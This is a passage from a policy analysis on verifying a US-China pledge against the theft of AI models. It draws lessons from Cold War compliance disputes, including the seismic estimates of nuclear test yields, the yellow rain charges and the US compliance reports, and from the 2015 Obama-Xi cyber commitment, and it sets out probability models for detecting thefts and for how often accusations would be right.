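Such evidence was easy to obtain for Krasnoyarsk, because nobody doubted that the Soviet government was building the radar. It has been much harder to obtain for stolen commercial secrets, even when the defendant was a company. The United States charged the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, over an alleged scheme to steal DuPont's method for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that prosecutors dropped the charges mid-trial. Another judge cleared the chip maker Fujian Jinhua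 of economic espionage after finding that prosecutors had not proved it took data from the American company Micron, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. These outcomes do not prove that the state had no role, but a government may struggle to persuade its allies of an accusation it failed to prove in court.

| Case | Total value | Number of incidents | Central direction |
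|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Little military value | One | Certain |
| INF procedural breaches | Almost none | Six kinds, including nearly 200 journeys | No sign of a plan to cheat |
| Undeclared SS-23s | 72 missiles | One programme in three countries | The United States found an undisclosed arrangement |
| Ding | Uncertain | One employee, more than 1,000 files | Not established |
| Distillation in 2026 | Unknown, possibly large | From six companies to millions of requests | "Likely" awareness only |

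No single column is enough to identify the cases that deserve a response. Officials would do better to group thefts that appear to have been directed by the same party, then add up the value of each group. They would use the number of incidents only as a reason to start investigating. A careful state could still keep its thefts from being grouped by hiring contractors who did not know about one another. To make this harder, officials could also group thefts whose proceeds reached the same recipient. They might be able to trace the proceeds without finding an order to steal.

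### The chance of noticing a pattern

A state that steals in small pieces risks discovery more often than one that steals everything at once. If it makes ten attempts, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, the chance that all ten go undetected is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Victims therefore have about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one.

Catching one small theft does not establish a pattern. The chance of catching at least two is 26 per cent, and the chance of catching at least three is only 7 per cent. The victims also need to know who was responsible. If they can identify the culprit in half of the cases they detect, they have a 40 per cent chance of attributing at least one theft and a 9 per cent chance of attributing at least two.

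The attempts may not be independent, because a thief who finds a method that the victims cannot detect will probably keep using it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the thief has such a method, and that otherwise each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of detection. The average chance of detection is still 10 per cent per attempt, but the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts falls from 65 per cent to 45 per cent. A thief who learns that a victim has discovered one attempt can also change methods, as the Chinese companies allegedly did when American providers blocked them.

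Discovering one theft can also help the victims find others, if they share what they learn. Suppose that after finding one theft they compare records and have a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the others. Their chance of catching at least two then rises from 26 per cent to about 65 per cent. Without sharing, they would have to double their chance of detecting each theft to get nearly the same improvement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation by early April 2026, according to The Next Web. They would also have to share information about break-ins and dishonest employees.

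## Case histories of mistaken accusations

Companies that compare their records will find more thefts, but also more coincidences that look like theft. A false accusation can damage a no-theft pledge as badly as an unnoticed theft. The best-documented example from arms control is the American charge that the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit. The charge was based largely on an error in estimating the size of the explosions from seismic measurements.

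### How the United States measured Soviet tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine (1993), in an article also called *The Politics of Verification*, recount how negotiators chose this limit. The director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it. The United States and the Soviet Union both said that they were observing the limit from 1976, although they did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

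Seismometers around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size, but estimating its yield took several steps. Analysts measured the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth and arrives first. They took its largest amplitude in the first few seconds, A, and the duration of one cycle, T, and calculated a magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C,

where C corrects for distance. After averaging the results from many stations, they found the yield Y from

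m = a + b log₁₀Y + bias correction.

The constants a and b came from explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada. The slope, b, is the rise in magnitude when the yield increases tenfold.

The bias correction was necessary because the same bomb produces different signals in different places. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly, so the uncorrected Nevada formula greatly overestimates the size of Soviet tests. An American test in Alaska in 1965 had already shown this kind of error, with the Nevada formula giving 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton bomb.

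Small errors in the correction matter because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. With a slope of 0.75, an error of 0.2 magnitude units changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal test of exactly 150 kilotons would then look like one of 277 kilotons.

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) uses a slope of 0.8 for large explosions in Nevada. Its formula gives the following yields for a magnitude of 6.2, about the highest the Soviet Union recorded in Kazakhstan after 1976.

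| Bias correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the American government's choice in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's preferred value for Kazakhstan | 173 kilotons |

Even the largest correction leaves the test above the limit. Evernden and Marsh acknowledged this, and suggested that the true bias might be larger or that local rock might have affected the signals. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used a correction of 0.35 and calculated that the six largest Kazakhstan tests of 1976–86 averaged about 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced their calculations. So seismologists who rejected the charge still disagreed by about 25 kilotons, and none of them could prove that every Soviet test was legal.

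Rayleigh waves provided a good independent check on the bias because they travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For the Soviet tests, uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as high as Rayleigh waves did.

### From a cautious estimate to a charge

The US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit in 1976. According to van der Vink and Paine, its scientific panel unanimously agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended a correction only about half as large as the data indicated. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet explosions. That caution is sensible for military planners, who have to prepare for the worst, but when the same estimates are used as the basis for an accusation, they make an innocent party look guilty.

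The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that the Carter administration had introduced the 1977 correction to avoid challenging Moscow. By its account, the correction made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons legal. A correction that removes an awkward violation deserves suspicion, but the Alaskan test had produced the same kind of error with an American bomb, so the need for a correction did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union.

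Officials also misunderstood or misrepresented random error. The government described its estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. A 300-kiloton explosion actually had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below.

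High readings were almost inevitable even if the Soviet Union kept to the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that 20 Soviet tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one reading of 225 or more. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, depending on the method used to estimate yields. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it.

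By 1987 the American government was evenly divided over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the defence secretary thought it had, while the State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not. President Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviet Union of a "likely violation". All six agencies had access to much the same seismic evidence, which supports Krass's argument in SIPRI's *Technology and politics* that judgements of non-compliance are inseparable from the political atmosphere in which they are made.

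Hafemeister believes that politics shaped the decision, because the charge relieved pressure on the United States to join Mikhail Gorbachev's proposed ban on all tests. He was on the losing side, so his account of the motive should be read with some caution. But the justification that the director of the arms control agency gave Congress in June 1988 was weak, because it treated a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation. He said the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and continued, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

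### The measurements of 1988

In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The Americans used CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield.

At the Nevada test, CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which suggested an American violation. American officials replied that the yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. Van der Vink and Paine point out that near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance to the CORRTEX cable by one metre shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

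The measurements nevertheless ended the dispute. Hafemeister says that they caused the political shift towards a finding of compliance, and that scientists later showed the higher bias correction was right. President Bush's report of February 1990 dropped the words "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the joint experiments made ratification possible that December.

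The United States could have had better data much earlier. The treaty required both sides to exchange yields and geological information for calibration, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, so the information that would have improved the measurements did not arrive until June 1988. Some experts questioned the value of this information because the treaty gave no way to check the yields a country declared.

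Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban used the dispute to delay it. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted such a ban, and the Reagan administration had other reasons to keep testing, so the accusation probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. But the accusation did make it easier to defend refusing to negotiate.

Investigators of AI theft can make errors like the one in the bias correction. If ten companies all assume that a hacking tool belongs to one country, when its makers have sold it to several, their reports will agree but may all be wrong. More reports would average out random mistakes but not a shared assumption. A government could look for such mistakes by testing its analysts on intrusions whose culprits it already knows, including some staged to resemble another country's work, and counting how often they name the wrong one.

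### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of poison attacks in Southeast Asia. Officials said the Soviet Union had supplied its communist allies there with trichothecenes, which are toxins made by moulds. Many victims were Hmong, a people in Laos who had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War.

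The evidence for the charge included refugees' accounts of aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by vomiting, bleeding and deaths. An American university laboratory found trichothecenes on plant material from Cambodia and later in samples from people said to be victims. The government also cited defectors and secret intelligence.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and other scientists found that the yellow spots were largely pollen and proposed that they were the droppings of wild honeybees. In 1984 Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley watched a swarm in Thailand release a shower of these droppings. American army chemists tested many other samples without confirming the toxins, and an American team that questioned refugees again found much of the testimony inconsistent or second-hand.

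The United States has never formally withdrawn the charge, and its defenders reply that bees do not explain the sick people or the laboratory's positive results. Bees are a strong explanation for the yellow spots, and the case for a Soviet toxin weapon now looks weak, but it is still unclear whether Laotian or Vietnamese forces attacked some Hmong villages with another chemical. No later measurement could settle the matter as CORRTEX did, because the samples had passed through many hands and nobody had recorded conditions at the sites soon enough. A company that suspects theft can avoid some of these problems by copying its logs at once and letting a second laboratory examine them.

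### Suspicion of Iraq and the arrest of a physicist

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. American officials suspected Iraq, which had an obvious motive. The deputy defence secretary called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

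Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. The intruders had exploited a known flaw in a common operating system, which they could do without a state's help. The timing and route of the intrusions were consistent with Iraqi involvement, but equally consistent with teenagers who happened to be active that month. The United States avoided a false accusation because it kept investigating before it acted.

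In May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested the physicist Xiaoxing Xi at his home in Pennsylvania. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, alleging that he had sent colleagues in China the design of a pocket heater, a device for making thin superconducting films. He had promised the American company that owned the design not to share it.

Xi's lawyers showed the emails to other physicists, including one of the heater's inventors, who said the drawings were of a different device. Prosecutors dropped the charges that September. By then Xi had lost his post as interim head of Temple University's physics department and had faced up to decades in prison for four months.

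An hour with the right expert might have prevented the case. Investigators could easily make the same mistake with AI, because two training programs can look alike to them when both follow a published method. The engineers best able to tell the programs apart often work for the company alleging the theft, so a government should also ask someone with no stake in the answer.

### How often a charge would be right

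A test that seems fairly accurate can produce mostly false charges if real thefts are rare among the cases tested. Suppose investigators look into 1,000 suspected thefts, of which 100 are real. Their test flags 80 per cent of the real thefts and 10 per cent of the other cases. That makes 80 real thefts and 90 innocent events, so 80 of the 170 charges based on the test, or 47 per cent, are correct.

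In general, if p is the share of suspicions that are real, s the share of real cases the test catches and f the share of innocent cases it flags, then

P(charge is right) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

Catching more thieves would barely make accusations more reliable. Even if the test caught every real theft, only 53 per cent of accusations would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would instead raise that figure to 82 per cent. In Baliga and colleagues' model, fewer false alarms likewise always strengthen deterrence.

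A second test can help just as much. If investigators rechecked the 170 flagged cases with an equally accurate test that makes independent mistakes, it would confirm 64 of the real thefts and nine of the innocent events, so 88 per cent of the remaining charges would be right. But 36 of the 100 real thefts would escape a charge, up from 20. If the second test shared all the first one's errors, as would happen with two seismologists using the same bias correction, it would confirm all 170 cases and the share of correct charges would stay at 47 per cent.

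Nobody knows p for AI theft. It is probably much higher when weights have left the network at night than when a rival model gives similar answers, so the same forensic finding can justify a charge in the first case but not in the second.

### What a wrong charge costs

An innocent state that faces sanctions may retaliate, as China threatened to do in September 2026. It may also conclude that keeping the pledge brings no benefit. If the accuser then leaves the pledge, both countries lose a restraint that was working, and the accused may begin the thefts it was wrongly accused of.

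A mistaken accusation can harm individuals even if diplomats later repair relations. Under a pledge between the United States and China, Chinese-born researchers would be the most likely to face mistaken suspicion. Some might leave the United States for China, taking with them some of the know-how the pledge was meant to protect.

Mistaken accusations also make later accusations harder to believe. The American and British governments went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. In 2013, the British government accused Syria of a chemical attack. Prime Minister David Cameron admitted that Iraq had damaged public trust, and Parliament voted against military action. UN inspectors soon confirmed the use of sarin but did not identify who had used it.

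Staying silent about a theft can also do harm. A thief whom nobody confronts can steal the next model, other companies may leave the same flaw unfixed, and a government that waits for certainty may never act. The harm is greatest while the intruder still has access. If the theft happened a year ago, another month of investigation does little harm.

### Matching the proof to the response

Let F be the harm from acting against an innocent party and M the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less harm on average if the probability of guilt is greater than F/(F + M). The ratios in this table are invented, but they illustrate how much this threshold should vary.

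| Response | F compared with M | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn companies and repair flaws, naming nobody | One ninth | 10% |
| Question the suspected state privately | One half | 33% |
| Accuse it publicly | Four times | 80% |
| Impose sanctions | Nine times | 90% |
| Abandon the pledge | Nineteen times | 95% |

The 47 per cent charge would justify only a warning and a private question. Although a mild option can tempt an unsure government away from a severe one, asking privately is sensible because the answer may help to clear or implicate the accused. Imprisoning somebody should require proof beyond reasonable doubt whatever the ratio, because almost all the harm from a mistake falls on the defendant rather than the government.

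The size of the suspected violation also matters. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the test ban to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police do not ticket a driver whose radar reading is 58.7, the equivalent of 160 kilotons, because speedometers and radar are both imprecise. By the same reasoning, it would take a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely. The treaty's negotiators had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

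Governments should choose these standards before they have a suspect, because an accuser that can change the standard afterwards can treat almost any evidence as sufficient or almost any pledge as unverifiable. In 1974 American officials considered a factor of two accurate enough to verify the test ban. By the late 1980s they were insisting on a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy they claimed for CORRTEX.

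## What public compliance reports record

A government that has set its standards of proof in advance still has to show that it applies them. The United States does this for arms control through an annual report to Congress on whether it and other countries are keeping their commitments. A no-theft pledge would need something similar, or allies and companies would hear about compliance only when somebody made an accusation. The arms control reports are an imperfect model, since some critics think they neglect compliance and others think they miss violations.

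### What the law requires

Congress passed two reporting requirements in 1985, one of which covered only Soviet compliance. It had replaced both by 1994. Under the present law, the president must report by 15 April each year. The secretary of state prepares the report and must get the director of national intelligence to agree to it, but only has to consult the secretaries of defence and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Until 1999 the director of the arms control agency prepared it and only had to consult the head of the CIA, so the change gave the intelligence agencies something close to a veto.

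For every agreement where compliance is in doubt, the president must describe the problem and the attempts to resolve it, assess any damage to American interests, and recommend remedies. Each year's report must include any significant question until the government resolves it and tells Congress how. If the president misses the deadline, the director of national intelligence must assess other countries' compliance by 15 June.

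Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Measures against persons involved in activities that violate arms control treaties*, gives the treasury secretary 30 days after the annual report to send Congress a follow-up report on persons who violate treaties. A note in the U.S. Code also requires the defence secretary to tell the president about a possible violation that seriously threatens national security if the annual report omits it or treats it very differently than he does.

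The latest edition that is easy to find is the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), published in April 2025 and covering 2024. The department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led the work. In July 2025 the department merged that bureau with its non-proliferation bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, according to *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, Senate testimony by the under secretary in charge (DiNanno, 2026). The new bureau presumably now leads the work. The legal duty to report still stood in September 2026. Searches found no 2026 edition, though one may exist.

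### How officials grade their findings

The State Department uses "violation" for conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a binding agreement. If officials suspect a violation but are unsure of the facts or the law, they call it a "compliance concern". They use "adherence" instead of "compliance" for political promises, which are not legally binding. A no-theft pledge would probably be a political promise, so officials would call even a proven theft "non-adherence", which sounds much milder than "violation".

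Most countries' entries have four parts: the finding, the conduct behind it, the analysis, and the efforts to resolve it. The 2025 report still includes a suspicion about Burma because Burma has not dispelled it. Officials found that the evidence did not support concluding that Burma had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but they remained concerned about its past nuclear work. They had set out their reasons mainly in 2011 and 2012 and had no new analysis to offer.

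A country's absence from a public report also doesn't necessarily mean that it complied, because officials may put some findings only in annexes classified as secret or top secret. By law, the annexes must include the details of what the intelligence agencies know about possible violations, but the public report need not.

The United States devoted about four of the 51 pages to its own conduct and found itself in compliance with every obligation. When other countries raise a "legitimate" concern, officials review the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance", an aim that makes a finding of compliance likely.

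### The comparison the Senate asked for

When the Senate approved START in 1992, it required the president to produce a fuller report within 180 days. He had to list both the violations and probable violations of five agreements and the acts of compliance, and compare the military significance of the two. The Foreign Relations Committee expected the report to include the numbers of missiles, silos and launchers destroyed, and of inspections carried out with and without difficulty.

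Hafemeister measured the report that arrived in March 1993.

| Subject | Pages in the whole report | Pages on the INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 11 | 4 |
| Acts of compliance | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Comparison of the two | 1.3 | 0.2 |

On the INF Treaty, officials wrote only that the Soviet Union had eliminated everything it had declared. They left out the inspection figures and the committee's already published count of 1,846 Soviet missiles, able to carry 3,154 warheads, against 856 American warheads. Their comparison was one sentence saying that, on balance, the treaty's achievements had "strengthened western security". They also dropped the words "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the committee's title for the report.

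The reports could have compared, in a few lines, the most serious INF charge with the missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed. The charge concerned 72 undeclared SS-23s, which carried one warhead each. The destroyed missiles could carry about 44 times as many warheads in total.

Page counts are a crude measure of bias, since a disputed act takes paragraphs to explain while the number of destroyed missiles fits on one line. Hafemeister was also on the committee's staff when it drew up the requirement, so he was judging the response to a request he had helped to write. But neither point excuses officials for omitting figures they had at hand, or for barely attempting the comparison that was the purpose of the requirement.

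Hafemeister thinks the officials did not want to say anything good about arms control. They may also have reused the format of their annual reports on Soviet violations out of habit. Reports on AI theft could become one-sided for either reason. If the office that writes them was set up to catch thieves, it will probably report mostly thefts unless the law specifies what else it must count.

Congress has since fixed only part of this. The law now requires officials to report what each country has done to its forces in order to comply. But they must assess overall military significance only for breaches of nuclear non-proliferation commitments, and the law does not require them to compare breaches with compliance.

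### The complaint that reports miss violations

Schneider (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *The INF Treaty and New START*, a collection of essays on Russian cheating. He calls even the best compliance reports a "snapshot in time" and says some administrations ignored the duty to produce them or put very little in the public versions.

In 2012, after Congressman Michael Turner had written to senior officials about possible Russian violations of the INF Treaty, a Pentagon official promised more information in the next compliance report. The public edition that August did not mention the issues Turner had raised. The State Department first publicly accused Russia over the 9M729 cruise missile in July 2014.

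This shows that the public report left out an unresolved question, a serious fault in a document meant to inform Congress, but not that officials already knew the answer in 2012. They may have been unsure, or may have covered the matter in a classified annex. Schneider also raises five Russian issues under the INF Treaty, while the 2014 finding covered only the cruise missile. He knows how officials make such judgements because he formerly held Pentagon posts in arms control and verification. He also firmly opposes recent treaties with Russia, and his *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) is subtitled "Trump Made the Right Decision".

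Hafemeister and Schneider could both be right, because a report can devote pages to missiles parked outside the correct boundary and still miss a new cruise missile. A third complaint, from the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, is that the 2020 edition offered little evidence for its charges.

The reports also include favourable findings. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, the 2020 edition accused Russia over nuclear testing but also recorded that Russia was still complying with New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. DefenceTalk's *State Department Issues Report Card on Weapons Agreements* describes an older edition that praised Libya for giving up its weapons programmes and Albania for agreeing to destroy old chemical weapons.

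Changes in wording between reports can be hard to interpret. American officials judged that Russia "may have exceeded" New START's limit on deployed warheads by a small number for part of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. According to Schneider, the State Department said in 2026 that Russia had likely exceeded the treaty's central limits more than once over several years. Officials may have obtained better intelligence, or a new administration may have read the old intelligence differently. Outsiders have to spot such changes themselves, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation did for an earlier edition in *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019).

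### How to record a theft that did not happen

Most of the acts of compliance in these reports can be seen or counted. Inspectors saw Soviet crews destroy missiles, and Albania had a stock of chemical weapons to destroy. In its separate report on New START, the U.S. Department of State (2025) had to detail each side's reductions and say whether it could certify that Russia was complying. By contrast, a state keeps a no-theft pledge by having its hackers leave servers alone, so the servers' owners have nothing to report.

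A year without known thefts is some evidence of compliance, but its weight depends on how well victims were looking. Let c be the probability, before the year begins, that the state is complying, and d the probability that at least one theft would come to light if it were not. If nothing comes to light, and false alarms are ignored, then

P(complying) = c / [c + (1 − c)(1 − d)].

Suppose c is 50 per cent. If d is 60 per cent, a quiet year raises the probability of compliance to 71 per cent. If d is only 20 per cent, the probability rises to 56 per cent, so the government learns almost nothing. A second quiet year would raise these probabilities to 86 and 61 per cent, provided that the thief has no method that escapes detection every time.

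A statement that officials found no thefts is therefore close to meaningless without an estimate of d. Nobody can measure d exactly, but a government could publish the evidence it has: how many developers searched their networks, how many months of logs they kept, and how often their staff caught hired hackers in tests. If reported thefts fell in a year when half the developers stopped reporting, readers would then know that the drop might not mean fewer thefts.

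Officials could also record visible acts by the other state, such as answering an inquiry within a week, handing over a contractor's server records, prosecuting a hacker or shutting down a service that resold access to American models. These acts would deserve their own section, with as much room for detail as the violations. They are weaker evidence of compliance than a destroyed missile, because a state can prosecute a few freelancers while its intelligence service keeps stealing.

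### What a report on AI theft would contain

A basic entry should cover one theft, or one group of thefts that appear to have been directed by the same people or to have had the same recipient. This invented example shows what an entry might include.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Complete weights of a model due for release in four months |
| Significance | High: nothing comparable was free to download, and the recipient had the chips to run it |
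| Who took it | A contractor in country X (90% confidence) |
| The state's role | Knowing support (65%); direct orders (30%) |
| Does the pledge forbid it? | Yes, if the state supported it |
| Change since the last report | Support raised from 40% after a former employee of the contractor gave evidence |
| Response | Private inquiry in March, no answer; sanctions on the contractor in July |

The separate lines on the state's role and on what the pledge forbids correct a weakness in the arms control wording. A "compliance concern" can mean that officials don't know what a state did, or that they know what it did but not whether the agreement forbids it. Distillation could easily raise the second kind of doubt. The September 2026 advisory on distillation gave no numbers for how sure the agencies were of each charge, so readers could not tell.

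Reports need to give totals alongside the entries, including suspicions that led to no accusation against a country. Suppose officials investigated 40 suspected thefts in a year. They concluded that no theft had occurred in 22, blamed criminals or employees acting alone for eight, could not identify a culprit in six, and attributed four to country X. If the report left out the other 36, the four would look like all of the government's evidence, and readers could not judge how readily it accuses other countries. Listing cleared cases would also force officials to explain a reversal, such as the one over Soviet nuclear tests, instead of quietly changing the wording.

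Old suspicions also need an end date. The duty to repeat a question until the government resolves it works well for a radar, because the government can settle the matter by dismantling it. But no country can prove that it does not hold a copy of a file, so a suspicion of theft could stay in the report for as long as Burma's nuclear work has. Officials could move a case to a closed list after, say, three years without new evidence, and reopen it if any appeared.

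An intelligence service could compare the published list with its own operations and learn which thefts nobody had noticed. There are also so few leading developers that an entry about an unreleased model might identify the victim. The public version would therefore have to appear late and give ranges for the less serious incidents, with exact dates and methods in a classified annex. The column on responses also carries a risk, because a state that reads that only one attributed theft in four led to sanctions may conclude that stealing is fairly safe. But it would probably have noticed the lack of sanctions anyway, and Congress could use the figure to embarrass the administration.

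It is unclear which part of the State Department would write such a report. The Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation presumably has experience with compliance work, but DiNanno told the Senate that a new Bureau of Emerging Threats leads on AI-related threats and on punishing adversaries who use AI maliciously. The new bureau would be a poor choice to judge compliance because it is also responsible for punishing violators. Whichever bureau writes the report, the director of national intelligence should have to agree to it, as with arms control, and agencies that disagree should be able to publish their own estimates.

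### Who should write it

The American charge that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon shows what a government can and cannot achieve by reporting alone. On 6 February 2026 DiNanno announced that China had carried out a test on 22 June 2020. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reported that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which monitors explosions, replied the same day that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the 2020 date. The two statements could both be true, because the organization's network reliably detects only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and DiNanno had spoken of preparations for tests in the hundreds of tons.

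Later that month an American official released some of the evidence, a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 recorded in Kazakhstan, which he called a "probable explosion". China's ambassador said the charge was a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The United States could draw on secret intelligence and speak without China's consent, which no international body could have done. But the United States also had an interest in the answer, since President Trump had already called for new American tests. A report by a single country is most believable when it goes against that country's interest, for example by clearing a rival or admitting a breach of its own.

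Jointly written reports have the opposite strengths. The United States and the Soviet Union settled several INF disputes in their Special Verification Commission, and neither could later dismiss an agreed outcome as propaganda. But each side can block a joint text, so it will mostly cover matters they have already resolved. A joint report on AI theft might list inquiries sent, answers received and cases closed, but it would never include a finding that China had stolen a model.

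An independent author can apply the same test to every country. The ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) is the latest in a series published yearly since 2015 on the Arms Trade Treaty. Only 46 of the treaty's 118 parties reported fully in 2025 on the previous year's imports and exports, according to Diario Libre's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* (2026). Peru did best, while Germany and China were among those that fell short. Rates like these are hard to dismiss as an attack on one country. But they measure whether states file their reports, and the monitor warns that poor reporting makes it harder to judge whether states obey the treaty.

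The IAEA can go further because states let its inspectors in. American officials rely on its findings about North Korea's reactor in their own compliance report. An independent body for AI theft would need similar access to developers' logs. American companies would hesitate to give that access to a body with Chinese members, but China would not trust a body that had none.

It would be more practical for the victim's government to write the report and for an auditor with access to the secret annex to check it. The United States already has a suitable auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO's *International Commitments* (June 2026) called on the State Department to make its reports to Congress on international agreements more timely and complete. GAO could also check whether the public totals match the classified ones, whether officials counted the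 cases they cleared, and whether the stated confidence levels have proved accurate over the years. Beijing would be no more likely to accept the findings, but allies deciding whether to join sanctions would not have to rely only on the accuser's word.

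## The 2015 US-China commitment as a before-and-after test

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial benefit, a promise much like a no-theft pledge for AI. Security firms were already counting Chinese break-ins, so the numbers before and after can be compared. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on a no-theft pledge, but it is a poor experiment because the United States was threatening sanctions and China was reorganising its armed forces over the same period.

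### What the two presidents promised

In the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), each government promises not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same sentence in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), so the two sides at least agreed on the wording. The Chinese list also has a broader statement that states should not misappropriate trade secrets for their companies' benefit. This statement isn't limited to hacking, so it would cover a government that paid an engineer to carry trade secrets out on a portable drive.

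The commitment not to "knowingly support" theft did not rule out thefts that a government did not sponsor. In the White House transcript *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama recounted Xi's statement that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but hoped Xi would show that the government was not sponsoring theft and took it seriously when it learned that others were stealing. The commitment does not require either government to stop thefts it knows about, though both separately agreed to cooperate, as far as their laws allowed, with requests to investigate hacking from their territory.

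The text of the commitment includes no method for verifying compliance. The governments agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year, to review how quickly and how well each answered the other's requests for help, and to set up a hotline. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, they held talks in December 2015 and June 2016, and the hotline was working by August 2016. Each government could use these arrangements to check whether the other responded to requests, but not whether hackers had stopped stealing.

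The United States would therefore have to rely on its own monitoring. Obama said at the press conference the question was whether actions would follow the words. He also repeated his threat of sanctions (Associated Press, *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying*, 2015).

Neither president admitted that his government had stolen commercial secrets. Obama said the American government did not spy for commercial gain, and Xi said China opposed and combated the theft of commercial secrets. The two governments therefore never agreed on how much theft there had been before the pledge, and measuring a reduction requires that baseline.

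### The exemption for national security

The commitment left both countries free to hack companies for national security. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) explains that the United States wanted its own agencies to be able to keep stealing foreign military and commercial secrets for that purpose, including information about dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, points out that neither president explained where commercial hacking ended and security hacking began.

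The distinction depends on the thief's intent, which a victim can rarely observe. The American security company FireEye found intruders collecting files on navigation software, which could be useful to a manufacturer or an army. FireEye wrote in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that it could not firmly classify this kind of spying without seeing how the thief used the data.

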